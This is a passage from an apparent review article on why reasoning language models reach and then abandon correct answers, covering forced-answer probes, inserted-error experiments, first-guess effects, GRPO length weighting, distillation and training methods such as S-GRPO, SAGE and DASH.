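| MathVerse | 28% | 15% | 58% |

Calculation errors were not the most common kind for any model on any set. The shares of the other two kinds varied a lot between models. On MathVision, for example, visual errors made up 74% of ThinkLite-VL's errors and 37% of R1-VL's.

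The brick count in the first section was a visual error. Once the model had written that two bricks were missing, its arithmetic was consistent, and it went from six to five. In a calculation error, a model correctly found an angle of 65°, then wrote 2x = 180° − 157° = 23° and concluded that x = 61°, although its equation gives 11.5°. The logical example is a question about which animal would decline if gulls disappeared. The model first gave the right answer, krill, then changed it to herring, even though, according to its explanation, herring would increase.

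These labels describe what went wrong in the text but don't explain why. The judge had the right answer and instructions to pick a category even in ambiguous cases, so it would have had to name a later error even if the right forced answer was only a lucky guess. A real error may also be a result of the model's shift towards the wrong answer. A model that already leans towards five might write that two bricks are missing because that fits five. One way to check would be to delete the false sentence, let the model continue many times from that point, and see whether it keeps the answer six.

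In Caldarella and colleagues' curve, the probability of still being right eventually drops to about 0.2. This cannot describe a typical trace, because the models gave the right final answer to most of the questions they had solved at some point. The line-by-line readings also show answers changing in both directions, so the models must have abandoned some right answers only temporarily.

### Where the chance of success falls

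Researchers can locate a harmful passage without a judge by sampling continuations from different points in a trace. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, cut traces at many points and generated 128 continuations from each. They call the share of continuations that reach the correct answer the potential of the text so far. If the potential is 0.7 before a passage and 0.3 after it, the passage lowered the model's chance of answering correctly by 40 percentage points.

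In one example, Qwen2.5-7B correctly set up an optimisation problem about a box, and the potential rose. It then tried a standard inequality between two kinds of average, which gave a lower bound below the true minimum. The step was not exactly wrong, but most continuations from there failed, and the potential dropped sharply. In this trace, though, the model moved on, noticed a symmetry in the problem and solved it.

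Bachmann and colleagues call such drops tangents, though a tangent doesn't require the model to have reached the right answer first. They counted tangents only in traces that ended in a right answer, on problems that the model sometimes failed. On MATH-500, they found tangents in 35–40% of traces from two reasoning models (Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-32B) and in 11–23% of traces from four models not trained to reason at length. They link the difference to overthinking, in which a reasoning model discards a right answer and tries a flawed alternative. The difference is less clear on AIME 2024, where Qwen3-32B had tangents in 18% of traces and Llama 3.1 70B, which is not a reasoning model, had them in 40%.

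A falling potential does not always indicate an error either. Suppose the potential is 0.5 and the model is equally likely to try method A, which would raise it to 0.8, or method B, which would lower it to 0.2. The average over both choices is still 0.5. But 80% of the traces that end right went through A, so their average potential after the choice is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. For traces that end wrong, the average falls to 0.32.

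Bachmann and colleagues prove that among traces that end right, the average potential never falls as the trace goes on. Because the average over all traces stays constant, the average among traces that end wrong can never rise. Some decline is therefore guaranteed in a failing trace, whatever the cause. A potential that first climbs close to 1 and then falls sharply would be much stronger evidence that the model lost an answer it had been likely to keep.

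### Four possible causes

A model could lose a right answer in at least four ways:

- It makes a new error and builds on it.
- It misreads the problem or loses track of it.
- It returns to a guess that it formed before reasoning.
- It has a correct result in its text but does not use it.

Researchers have tested versions of all four. The first two have the clearest causal support, because changing the text made models fail problems they could otherwise solve. Support for the third comes from one model on a simple task, and the fourth has the weakest support. In every experiment, the researchers supplied the error, distraction, guess or solution. None started from a trace in which the model had abandoned a right answer on its own.

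### A wrong result among correct steps

*Process or Result?* (Cui, Hooi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one wrong result can override correct working. The researchers took correct traces from DeepSeek-R1 and changed digits in the calculated results, but left the steps as they were. They gave the question and the altered trace to a model that could solve the question unaided, and described the trace as the model's own previous thought. They call it "compromising thought" when a model adopts the altered result.

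One of the questions was 38,697,082 × 4,133,991, which is 159,973,388,714,262. Cui and colleagues changed one digit of the result in the trace, making it 159,973,389,714,262. DeepSeek-R1 worked through the multiplication again and reached the correct final addition, 159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082, but then wrote the altered result as the sum.

If T is the number of altered digits and C the number of those that the model copied, its score is

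compromising rate = T / (2T − C)

On word problems with one altered digit, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao copied the wrong digit every time (average score 1.00), o1 about a third of the time (0.67) and o3-mini never (0.50). These rates follow from the scores because a model gets 1 for copying the digit and 0.5 for not copying it. But there were only six word problems, and DeepSeek-R1 seems to have produced a final answer on just three of them.

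Even when told in the prompt that the previous thought was wrong, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao copied the altered digit every time. DeepSeek-R1 stopped copying it only when Cui and colleagues also made its output begin with a statement that its earlier thinking was incorrect.

These results seem to conflict with the earlier experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which a small distilled model still gave the right final answer 93.6% of the time after they inserted a false correction into its reasoning. The errors in the two experiments may have differed in how easy they were to notice. One wrong digit out of fifteen is easy to miss, and checking it requires a long multiplication. Cui and colleagues found that models were generally better at resisting the error when more digits were wrong. They also found that models given an altered trace often reasoned for much less time than when they solved the problem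 from scratch, which suggests that the models checked the result only briefly.

A new error can change the final answer even when the steps around it are correct. It is less clear how often this happens with errors that models make themselves, which may be easier or harder to catch.

### Losing track of the problem

In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2026) tested whether models could recover from a much larger disturbance. They used 15 open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and mathematics problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts. They cut each model's trace somewhere in its first 80%, inserted the opening of a trace that the same model had written for a different question, and let the model continue.

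The models went on to solve the original problem 74.9% of the time on average, so the distraction made them fail about a quarter of the problems they normally solved reliably. On programming problems, the average was 59.1%.

Better mathematical ability did not ensure that a model recovered. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average score on the mathematics benchmarks (82.6%) but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time.

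This shows that text about the wrong problem can cause a model to fail a question it would otherwise get right. Misreading a diagram is a subtler mistake, because the model then works on a problem close to the right one. Visual errors were one of the two most common kinds of error in Caldarella and colleagues' traces, but no comparable experiment has tested their effect.

### The pull of a first guess

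*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model forms a guess as soon as it reads the question. If its reasoning later reaches a different answer, the conflict makes it more likely to keep rechecking. To measure the guess, the researchers made the model answer 64 times without reasoning and compared those answers with its final one.

They tested DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on letter counting, logic puzzles and AIME problems. Traces were 21–43% longer for the half of the questions on which the guesses differed more from the final answer. The models took about equally long to reach their first written answer whether the guesses were close or not, and most of the extra text came afterwards. This is some evidence against the explanation that harder questions produced both the worse guesses and the longer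 traces.

Dang and colleagues then ran two experiments on the 14-billion-parameter model. In one, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model had written its first answer. This shortened the rest of the trace by 31% to 54%, depending on the question set. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point on letter counting and rose on the harder sets. On AIME 2025, for example, the model solved 14 of the 30 problems, up from 11. The researchers attribute these gains largely to preventing endless repetition, rather than to preserving right answers that the model would have abandoned.

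Deleting the question removes more than the first guess, because the model can no longer check its answer against the problem. It would probably stop sooner even if it had never guessed. The link between guesses and trace length also weakened, which is a more specific result. On AIME 2024, traces for questions with distant guesses were 43% longer with the question in place and 12.5% longer with it deleted.

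The other experiment changed the guess itself. Dang and colleagues trained the model on statements that gave wrong answers to 500 letter-counting questions on which its guesses had been close to its final answer. They also trained it on correct statements about 500 questions on which its guesses had been far off. As a control, they used statements about other questions.

| Questions | Training statements | Average trace length | Accuracy |
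|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses close to final answer | Wrong, other questions | 355.5 tokens | 89.5% |
| Guesses close to final answer | Wrong, same questions | 454.9 tokens | 83.4% |
| Guesses far from final answer | Correct, other questions | 600.8 tokens | 67.0% |
| Guesses far from final answer | Correct, same questions | 412.1 tokens | 76.6% |

Wrong statements about the same questions made traces 28% longer and reduced the number of correct answers by about 30 out of 500. This is good evidence that what a model has learned about an answer affects both how long it reasons and whether its final answer is right. It doesn't show that the model first worked out the right count and then returned to the wrong one it had learned, because the figures cover only trace length and final accuracy. Letter counting is also a task where a memorised answer can easily compete with a short calculation.

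Dang and colleagues suggest that the first guess returns when the model looks back at the question. Attention measures how much each earlier token contributes to the model's processing of the current one. In the letter-counting traces, attention to the question rose to more than four times its usual level when the model wrote a word such as "wait". When DeepSeek-R1 counted the letter r in "strawberry", for example, it correctly reached three. Its attention then shifted from the counting to the question, and it wrote "Wait". This pattern fits the explanation, but a model would also need to look back at the question to check its answer properly.

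### Rechecking is not the same as changing the answer

A conflict with the first guess may make a model recheck its answer without changing it. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues examined three 32-billion-parameter models on mathematics, science and general knowledge in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026). They counted sentences in which the model arrived at an answer and could plausibly have stopped. In 84–89% of traces, the model gave the same answer in all of these sentences, typically five to nine times. Only the other 11–16% could contain a right answer that the model stated in such a sentence and later replaced.

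Cheng and colleagues also tested whether lower confidence makes a model recheck its answer. They had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each stated answer, then took the difference between its average activations for high and low ratings. They added this difference to the activations at the end of a stated answer or subtracted it from them. Subtracting it, which lowers confidence, raised the probability of a next word like "Wait" or "But" by 36 to 42 percentage points, while adding it lowered that probability by 22 to 34 points.

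Steering toward lower confidence for the rest of the trace added about 2,500 tokens and nearly five statements of an answer. Steering toward higher confidence removed about 1,300 tokens and four statements. Accuracy hardly changed in either case, but this does not show that extra rechecking is harmless, because the steering strengths were chosen to keep accuracy nearly constant. Raising confidence from the start of the trace lowered accuracy on harder problems. For Olmo 3 32B on AIME 2026, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, probably because the model skipped some useful corrections.

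The experiment shows that a change in confidence can cause rechecking, but not that confidence normally determines whether models recheck. In unsteered traces, Olmo 3 32B and Qwen3 32B were more likely to stop when their activations pointed further in the high-confidence direction. The distilled model showed no such association. The models also sometimes stopped without being confident, and in those cases their traces mentioned only that they had already spent a lot of time.

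### Correct results that the model does not use

Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, inserted complete correct solutions into models' traces. They tested three models on AIME 2024 problems: a 70-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepScaleR. They split each trace at the words "Wait" and "Alternatively". After each part, they added the solution and let the model continue. They introduced the solution with "Alternatively", as if the model had written it.

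The models often kept reasoning for thousands of tokens and sometimes rejected the correct solution. On one problem, DeepScaleR almost always gave a wrong final answer even though its trace contained the correct solution. In another case, a model accepted the inserted answer only after nearly 3,000 more tokens, writing that, given the time, "the initial calculation of 315 might be correct".

The study reports how much more text the models wrote but not how often they rejected a correct solution. It also does not compare correct solutions with wrong ones. A model that rejected both equally often might simply distrust text that does not follow from its own reasoning, which would be sensible if it could not check the solution. Failing to accept someone else's solution is also different from abandoning one's own.

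Li and Goyal also tested whether models could use correct reasoning they were given. For each model, they chose questions it had solved at most once in eight attempts and gave it the first 20–80% of a stronger model's trace. On the mathematics questions that met this criterion for every tested model, no model solved more than 9.2% with this help.

Bachmann and colleagues found the opposite on AIME 2025, where giving Qwen3-0.6B as little as a fifth of a stronger model's trace clearly raised its accuracy. They did not restrict the test to questions that the weaker model could almost never solve, which may explain the difference. A model may be able to use a correct result only when it can nearly solve the problem itself. If a model reached its abandoned answers by sound reasoning, they would mostly be answers to problems of this kind.

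### When an answer becomes firm

A model can abandon an answer more easily while it is still undecided. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence where the model's confidence rises most the commitment boundary. A mid-guess is an answer that the model favours with some confidence before that boundary and then abandons.

For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, two traces for the same problem typically shared most of their mid-guesses, with a median overlap of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same mid-guess also tended to appear at a similar point in each trace. The model therefore seems prone to certain wrong answers on a given problem, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that a few problems accounted for a large share of the abandoned correct answers.

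*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested whether signals of commitment in a model's activations affect its answer. The researchers removed the component of the activations that corresponded to the answer's token. For a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on ProsQA, a set of logic questions, this changed whether the answer was right in up to 55% of cases. The component therefore affects the answer, but removing it may only have stopped the model from writing that token, without changing an earlier decision.

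*Drop the Act* (2026) defines commitment differently, placing it at the first point where the model would answer correctly if forced to answer, whatever happens afterwards. By that definition, every trace with an abandoned correct answer contains a commitment to the right answer, even if the model favoured it for only one sentence.

Scalena and colleagues' boundary could fall before or after an abandoned correct answer. If the largest rise in confidence comes with the wrong answer, the right one was an intermediate guess that the model dropped while still undecided. If it comes with the right answer, the model gave up an answer that had seemed firm. It is unclear which case is more common, because they in effect kept only traces that ended with the right answer.

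## Does training teach models to second-guess correct answers?

Models can question their own answers before anyone trains them to reason. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics problems to a range of base models, which have only learned to continue text. Nearly all the models produced some self-reflection. On a problem about Pascal's triangle, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the same model after reinforcement learning, reflected more often, but more reflection did not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

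Reinforcement learning and imitation of long traces can therefore both make a model recheck its answers more often than it already did. But more rechecking does not necessarily lead a model to abandon more correct answers, so the two behaviors need separate explanations.

### What a final-answer reward encourages

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 5 and a model attempts it three times. In the first trace it writes 5 and stops. In the second it writes 5 and confirms it three times. In the third it writes 5 and then changes it to 6. A reward based only on the final answer gives these traces 1, 1 and 0. Rechecking doesn't lower the reward if the model keeps the right answer, which can explain why needless rechecking survives training. But the reward discourages switching from a right answer to a wrong one.

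*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) expresses the first point as a theorem. In its simplified model, each move in a trace either advances the solution, idles (by verifying or rephrasing, for example) or stops. The model earns the reward R = 1 if it has made enough advancing moves by the time it stops. Training maximises

J = E[R] − λE[T]

where E stands for the average over traces, T is the length of the trace and λ is the price of length. When λ is zero, as in most training of reasoning models, idling is free. But idling can never undo progress in this model, so a right answer cannot be lost. The theorem explains wasted text, not abandonment.

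Real rechecking can both correct and spoil answers. Let p be the share of answers that are right before a recheck, c the chance that the recheck corrects a wrong answer, and s the chance that it spoils a right one. The recheck then changes the average reward by

(1 − p)c − ps

Whenever this is positive, a final-answer reward favours rechecking, even if it costs the model some right answers.

An experiment in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* shows how many correct answers a model can lose by reconsidering. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered mathematics problems, then answered them again with an added instruction to reconsider. Across 320,000 pairs of answers, 32% of the first answers were right. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones, so the correction rate c and the spoiling rate s were both about 23%. Accuracy still rose by 8.4 points because the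 first attempt produced about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. If the model had started at 80% accuracy, the same rates would have lowered its accuracy by about 14 points. Some answers probably changed only because of randomness in sampling, but the calculation shows why a weak model can benefit from reconsidering every answer.

A model that rechecks more selectively can also lose right answers. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026) examined 1,132 responses in which an audio reasoning model reconsidered its answer. The model corrected 24% of the wrong answers and changed 8% of the right ones to wrong ones, for a net gain of 3.8 points. Rewarding correct final answers would reinforce this habit despite the losses. Reinforcement learning could therefore lead a model to abandon more right answers as a side effect of correcting more wrong ones.

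Training may also do little to discourage reversals because some models rarely make them. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, continuing from a right answer lowered a small model's accuracy by only 3.6 points, so there would be few such switches to penalise during training.

*Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) offers another explanation for needless rechecking, based on how reinforcement learning assigns credit. Every token in a successful trace gets the same credit, so training reinforces a useless recheck along with the reasoning that solved the problem. In the study, the model checked more as training progressed, both before and after it first reached the right answer.

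This can't be the whole explanation, because training also reinforces stopping when a trace stops at a right answer. If rechecking had no effect on the outcome, the reinforcement for rechecking and for stopping would balance out on average. One possibility is that checking before the answer helps, and the model carries the habit over to the text after it.

### The length effect in GRPO

Liu and colleagues trace part of the growth in length to group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method of reinforcement learning for reasoning models. For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses and compares their rewards. The advantage of response i is

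A_i = (R_i − mean reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the tokens of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO also averages over the tokens in each response. Apart from a limit on the size of each update, the weight of each token is therefore proportional to

A_i / |o_i|

where |o_i| is the number of tokens in the response.

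In a group of four responses, two right and two wrong, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each wrong response has an advantage of −1. If one wrong response has 1,000 tokens and the other has 10,000, GRPO gives each token a weight of −0.001 in the short response and −0.0001 in the long one. If the long response reached the right answer after 1,000 tokens and abandoned it during the other 9,000, the "Wait" that began the recheck gets only a tenth of the penalty applied to each token of the short response.

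The effect is the opposite for correct responses, because each token in a short one gets a larger positive weight. GRPO therefore favours shorter responses when the answer is right and longer ones when it is wrong. It still penalises a long trace that abandons a right answer, but less per token, so the length effect may allow reversals to persist without rewarding them.

To test the effect, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and with a corrected version called Dr. GRPO, which removes the divisions by length and by standard deviation. With both methods, responses grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept growing after the reward gains slowed, which Dr. GRPO largely prevented. Dr. GRPO also made wrong responses much shorter on the test problems. A shorter response can still reach a right answer and abandon it, so the drop in length doesn't show that fewer wrong responses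 did this.

Removing the division by the standard deviation may even weaken the pressure against some reversals. When seven of eight responses are right, GRPO gives the wrong one an advantage of −2.65, compared with −1 when four are right. Without the division, the values are −0.875 and −0.5. GRPO therefore puts relatively more weight on rare failures on easy questions, where a model has the most correct answers it could abandon.

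Later studies disagree somewhat on how much the length effect matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method produced longer outputs with both right and wrong responses than with right ones alone. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is modest in GRPO, because right and wrong responses roughly balance, but larger in GSPO, a variant that treats each response as a unit. In *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), correcting the bias did not change the main trends in accuracy.

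Many training recipes have since changed the weighting. DAPO, another method from 2025, gives every token equal weight across all responses, as *λ-GRPO* (2025) explains. In the example above, each token in the two wrong responses would get the same penalty, so the long response's total penalty would be ten times the short one's. *λ-GRPO* has the model learn the weighting during training.

### Learning to recheck by imitation

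A model trained on a larger model's reasoning traces is trained to reproduce all of their text, including every recheck after the correct answer. If developers keep only traces that end in the correct answer, the training data contains many harmless rechecks but no cases where the correct answer is abandoned for good. The smaller model could still copy the habit of rechecking without the larger model's ability to recognise a sound answer. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 writes about as much redundant text as models trained by reinforcement learning.

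Kang and colleagues tested what models learn from such traces, using the Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1 traces mentioned in the first section, which repeat the right answer many times. From each model's traces they made six training sets, cutting the traces after the first candidate answer in one set, after the second in the next, and so on up to the sixth. Each set contained 28 million tokens, so sets with shorter traces covered more questions, from 3,405 with six candidates per trace to 6,754 with one.

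They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on these sets and tested them on five sets of math problems. With traces from Qwen3-8B, models trained on six candidate answers wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens after their first answer than models trained on one, so imitation had taught them to recheck more. Their final accuracy was 4.05 points higher, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from rechecking.

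Kang and colleagues suggest that longer traces expose a model to more ways of solving each problem. That would explain why a model trained on rechecks gets better at first attempts, even if its own rechecks achieve little. Rechecking contributed more with traces from DeepSeek-R1, at 1.15 points of the 3.8-point gain, but most of the gain still came from first answers.

In another experiment, Kang and colleagues tested whether training on traces that correct mistakes teaches models to correct mistakes. For each of about 6,000 problems, they collected one Qwen3-8B trace that changed a wrong answer to a right one and another that only confirmed right answers. They varied the share of corrective traces in the training set from 0% to 100%.

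This made no consistent difference. The chance that a wrong candidate was followed by a right one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen. Accuracy varied by no more than 1.7 points for either model. The researchers did not report the chance that a right candidate was followed by a wrong one, so the training may have changed how often models abandoned right answers. If it did, any extra losses were too few to noticeably affect accuracy, or gains elsewhere offset them.

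### Before and after reinforcement learning

Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The table shows these results alongside those from imitation. The imitation figures are differences between training on six candidates and training on one.

| Training | Gain from first answers | Gain from rechecking |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, Qwen3-8B traces | +3.75 points | +0.3 points |
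| Imitation, DeepSeek-R1 traces | +2.65 points | +1.15 points |
| Reinforcement learning, 7-billion-parameter model | +7.7 points | +0.1 points |
| Reinforcement learning, 32-billion-parameter model | +4.6 points | +0.3 points |

The last column again combines gained and lost answers. None of its figures are negative, so training cannot have added more losses than corrections, but it may have added similar numbers of both.

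Few studies measure right-to-wrong switches before and after training, and the closest ones measure something slightly different. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* followed Qwen and Llama models through GRPO training, checking them every 50 steps. Changes of approach within a trace became neither more frequent nor more helpful. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, traces with a change of approach were about 6 percentage points less likely to be right than other traces on the same mathematics problem. However, a model can change approach without having reached a right answer, and these models' traces were not typical of long reasoning.

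*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) tracks switches from right to wrong and from wrong to right, but between successive attempts at a problem, not within one trace. On science questions, training raised the chance that Olmo 3 7B would follow a wrong attempt with a right one from about 29% to 51%. On programming problems, the same method lowered that chance for Qwen3-8B.

More self-correction doesn't always mean better reasoning. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), training raised one mathematics model's self-correction rate from 8.1% to as much as 19.1%. But for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the rate fell after training while accuracy improved. A model that makes fewer mistakes has less to correct, so researchers need to measure how often it keeps right answers as well as how often it fixes wrong ones.

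### Training models to stop

One way to discourage needless rechecking is to make it cost something. Dai, Yang and Si (2025), in *S-GRPO*, had the model write one full trace, then cut it at eight random points and forced an answer at each. They went through the answers in order and gave the nth right answer a reward of

1 / 2^(n − 1)

Wrong answers got nothing. Each answer's advantage was its reward minus the group's average.

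Suppose we cut a reasoning trace at three points, and the model's answer is wrong at the first and right at the next two. The table shows what happens when the full trace ends with a right answer and when it ends with a wrong one.

| | First cut: wrong | Second cut: right | Third cut: right | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward if the trace ends right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Advantage | −0.44 | +0.56 | +0.06 | −0.19 |
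| Reward if the trace ends wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Advantage | −0.38 | +0.63 | +0.13 | −0.38 |

The full trace gets a negative advantage even when its final answer is correct, because the model could have stopped sooner. If the model abandons the correct answer, the penalty is twice as large. In both cases, training most strongly reinforces stopping at the first correct answer.

Dai and colleagues tested this method on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using mathematics and science questions. Average trace length fell by 35–61% and accuracy rose by 0.7–6.1 points. However, much of the accuracy gain came from ordinary GRPO, which alone raised the distilled 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 6.0 points. The new method added 0.1 to 2.0 points over GRPO, so its main benefit was shorter traces.

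Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, took a different approach. They looked for short, correct traces that a model can produce but that ordinary sampling usually misses. Their method, SAGE, develops several traces in parallel. At each step it samples several continuations and keeps those with the highest average log-probability per token:

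Φ = (1/k) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_k)

Here p₁ to p_k are the probabilities the model gave to the k tokens written so far. SAGE accepts a trace it has kept when the reasoning in that trace ends.

Huang and colleagues' first version, which searched token by token, raised the accuracy of a distilled 7-billion-parameter model on 100 MATH-500 problems from 84% to 92% and cut the average response from 3,419 to 2,609 tokens. When they ranked the traces by the probability of the latest token alone, responses were even shorter, but accuracy fell to 79%. Traces to which the model assigned a high overall probability therefore tended to be short and correct.

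Huang and colleagues also found that ending the reasoning could give a trace the highest overall score even when the end marker was not a very likely next token. Ordinary sampling would often miss such an ending. They conclude that the model can implicitly detect when to stop.

That claim is stronger than the experiment supports. The search finds a different trace, so it does not show that the model could recognise a right answer in the trace it would ordinarily have written. The comparison also favoured the search. Ordinary sampling used high randomness, and responses were capped at 10,000 tokens, so longer ones were more likely to be cut off.

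The researchers then used SAGE in training. SAGE produced two of the eight responses in each question's group, and ordinary sampling produced the other six. The table gives the trained models' accuracy and average response length when they answered in the ordinary way.

| Model and questions | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B, MATH-500 | 83.2%, 4,882 tokens | 83.6%, 3,907 tokens | 84.8%, 2,915 tokens |
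| Distilled Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | 91.6%, 3,871 tokens | 92.0%, 3,219 tokens | 93.0%, 2,141 tokens |
| Distilled Qwen 7B, AIME 2025 | 37.1%, 12,540 tokens | 38.4%, 10,123 tokens | 38.0%, 6,583 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 67.3%, 18,342 tokens | 66.6%, 13,981 tokens | 66.6%, 10,052 tokens |

The two kinds of training used the same algorithm and differed only in how they produced two of the eight responses in each group. A final-answer reward can therefore teach a model to stop sooner if the group contains enough short, correct responses. GRPO's division by length probably helps, because it gives each token of a short, correct response more weight.

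The table also shows that reinforcement learning with a final-answer reward does not always lengthen reasoning. GRPO alone made these models' responses shorter, whereas responses grew longer in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Liu and colleagues started with a base model, while these models already wrote long traces.

Huang and colleagues measure redundancy by where the first correct answer appears in traces whose final answer is correct, so their measure excludes every abandoned correct answer. They show that models can learn to do without much of their rechecking, but not how many reversals this prevents.

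### Rewarding a model for keeping a right answer

Several methods from 2026 use a model's intermediate answers to set rewards or penalties during training. *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) forces an answer after each step, then rewards steps that make the model more confident in the right answer and penalises steps that reverse this gain. *EDIT* (2026) applies a similar idea to marking students' work, penalising the model when its provisional mark differs too much from the correct one. *APR* (2026) instead penalises text written after the answer has stopped changing, so it targets harmless rechecking rather than reversals.

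The most direct attempt to prevent abandonment is a method called DASH, by Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*. They use written candidates to find traces that abandon a right answer. Ordinary GRPO penalises all the text in such a trace, including the reasoning that found the right answer. DASH divides the trace at each written candidate and treats the parts differently:

- Text that leads to a right candidate gets a positive advantage, which shrinks each time the model merely confirms the same answer.
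- Text that leads to a wrong candidate gets a negative advantage, which can grow to three times its initial size as the passage continues.
- Text before the first candidate gets a small positive advantage if the model later abandons a right answer.

A trace that reaches the right answer and then abandons it gets partial credit. The less text that follows the switch, the more credit it gets. Such a trace therefore ranks above one that never reaches the right answer but below one that ends with it.

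Lee and colleagues trained Nemotron-4B, a small reasoning model from Nvidia, and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 46.1% |
| GRPO | 57.0% | 45.4% |
| GRPO with DASH | 57.5% | 47.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 58.1% | 50.3% |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 59.5% | 47.5% |

DASH raised average accuracy by 0.5 points when added to GRPO and by 1.3 points when added to Dr. GRPO. It also improved on GRPO by 1.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and by 4.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Lee and colleagues report that abandonment was most common on AIME 2025, so DASH should have helped most there, but adding it to Dr. GRPO lowered accuracy on that benchmark by 2.8 points.

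It is also unclear which part of the method helped. Without the partial credit, the average accuracy of GRPO with DASH fell to 54.6%, below both ordinary GRPO and the untrained model. Treating the parts of a trace differently therefore did not improve accuracy by itself.

DASH's effect on the text is clearer. Adding it to Dr. GRPO reduced phrases such as "let me try another" by 41%, while average length barely changed. With a simple bonus for short, correct responses, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 58.5%, compared with 61.8% for ordinary GRPO. Changing how a model revises its answers is evidently a separate goal from shortening its traces.

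A long trace can still prevent a model from giving a correct answer it has already reached, even if it never changes that answer. Lee and colleagues describe an AIME 2025 problem in which the model, before training with DASH, correctly calculated 2304 − 2025 = 279. It then kept rechecking the result until it reached the token limit, and never gave a final answer. After training with DASH, the model checked 279 once more and stopped.

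## Are abandoned correct answers knowledge or lucky hits?

A model that abandons a correct answer may have known it or may have reached it by luck. Even a model that knows nothing about a question will sometimes reach the correct answer if it changes its answer often enough. To tell the two cases apart, we first need to work out how many abandoned correct answers luck alone would produce.

### A model that knows nothing

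Suppose a question has K options and a model visits d different ones during its trace, then ends on one of them. If its path has nothing to do with which option is right, the final answer is right with probability 1/K. The model abandoned the other d − 1 options it visited, so the chance that the right answer is among those is

(d − 1)/K

A model that guesses among four options and visits two of them has a 25% chance of abandoning the right answer, the same as its chance of ending on it. Over 100 such questions, it would on average end on the right answer in 25, abandon it in 25 and never visit it in the other 50. Oracle stopping would double its accuracy to 50%, even though all its answers were guesses.

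Real models know the answers to many questions, so it is more useful to look only at the traces that end wrong. In those, a blind model's right answer is equally likely to be any of the other K − 1 options, and the chance that the model visited it is

(d − 1)/(K − 1)

In the GPQA results from Caldarella and colleagues, half of Qwen3's traces that ended in a wrong answer, and 57% of InternS1's, had an earlier point where the model gave the correct answer when forced to respond. Random switching among the four options could account for all of these cases if the failing traces visited an average of about 2.5 different options for Qwen3 and 2.7 for InternS1.

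A model could plausibly reach two or three different options in one trace. When Datta and colleagues forced an answer after every sentence on GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-4B changed its answer an average of 10.9 times per trace. Many of those changes must have gone back and forth between the same options, but ten changes are easily enough to reach two or three.

Counting a trace as right if it was right at any point is like letting students give several answers to each exam question. Researchers use a similar measure for separate attempts, called pass@k, which is the share of questions on which at least one of k attempts is right. For a model guessing blindly among four options, pass@k is 25% with one attempt, 68% with four and 94% with ten. Forced answers within one trace mostly repeat each other, so a hundred readings give far fewer chances to be right than a hundred guesses. The formula therefore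 uses the number of different options rather than the number of readings.

### Luck with a thousand possible answers

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. A model that guessed 20 different answers at random would reach and then abandon the right one on 1.9% of problems. To match the 33.3% that Caldarella and colleagues report for Qwen3 on AIME 2025, it would have to guess 334 different answers in each trace. Qwen3's traces averaged 372.5 lines, so it would need a new answer on almost every line.

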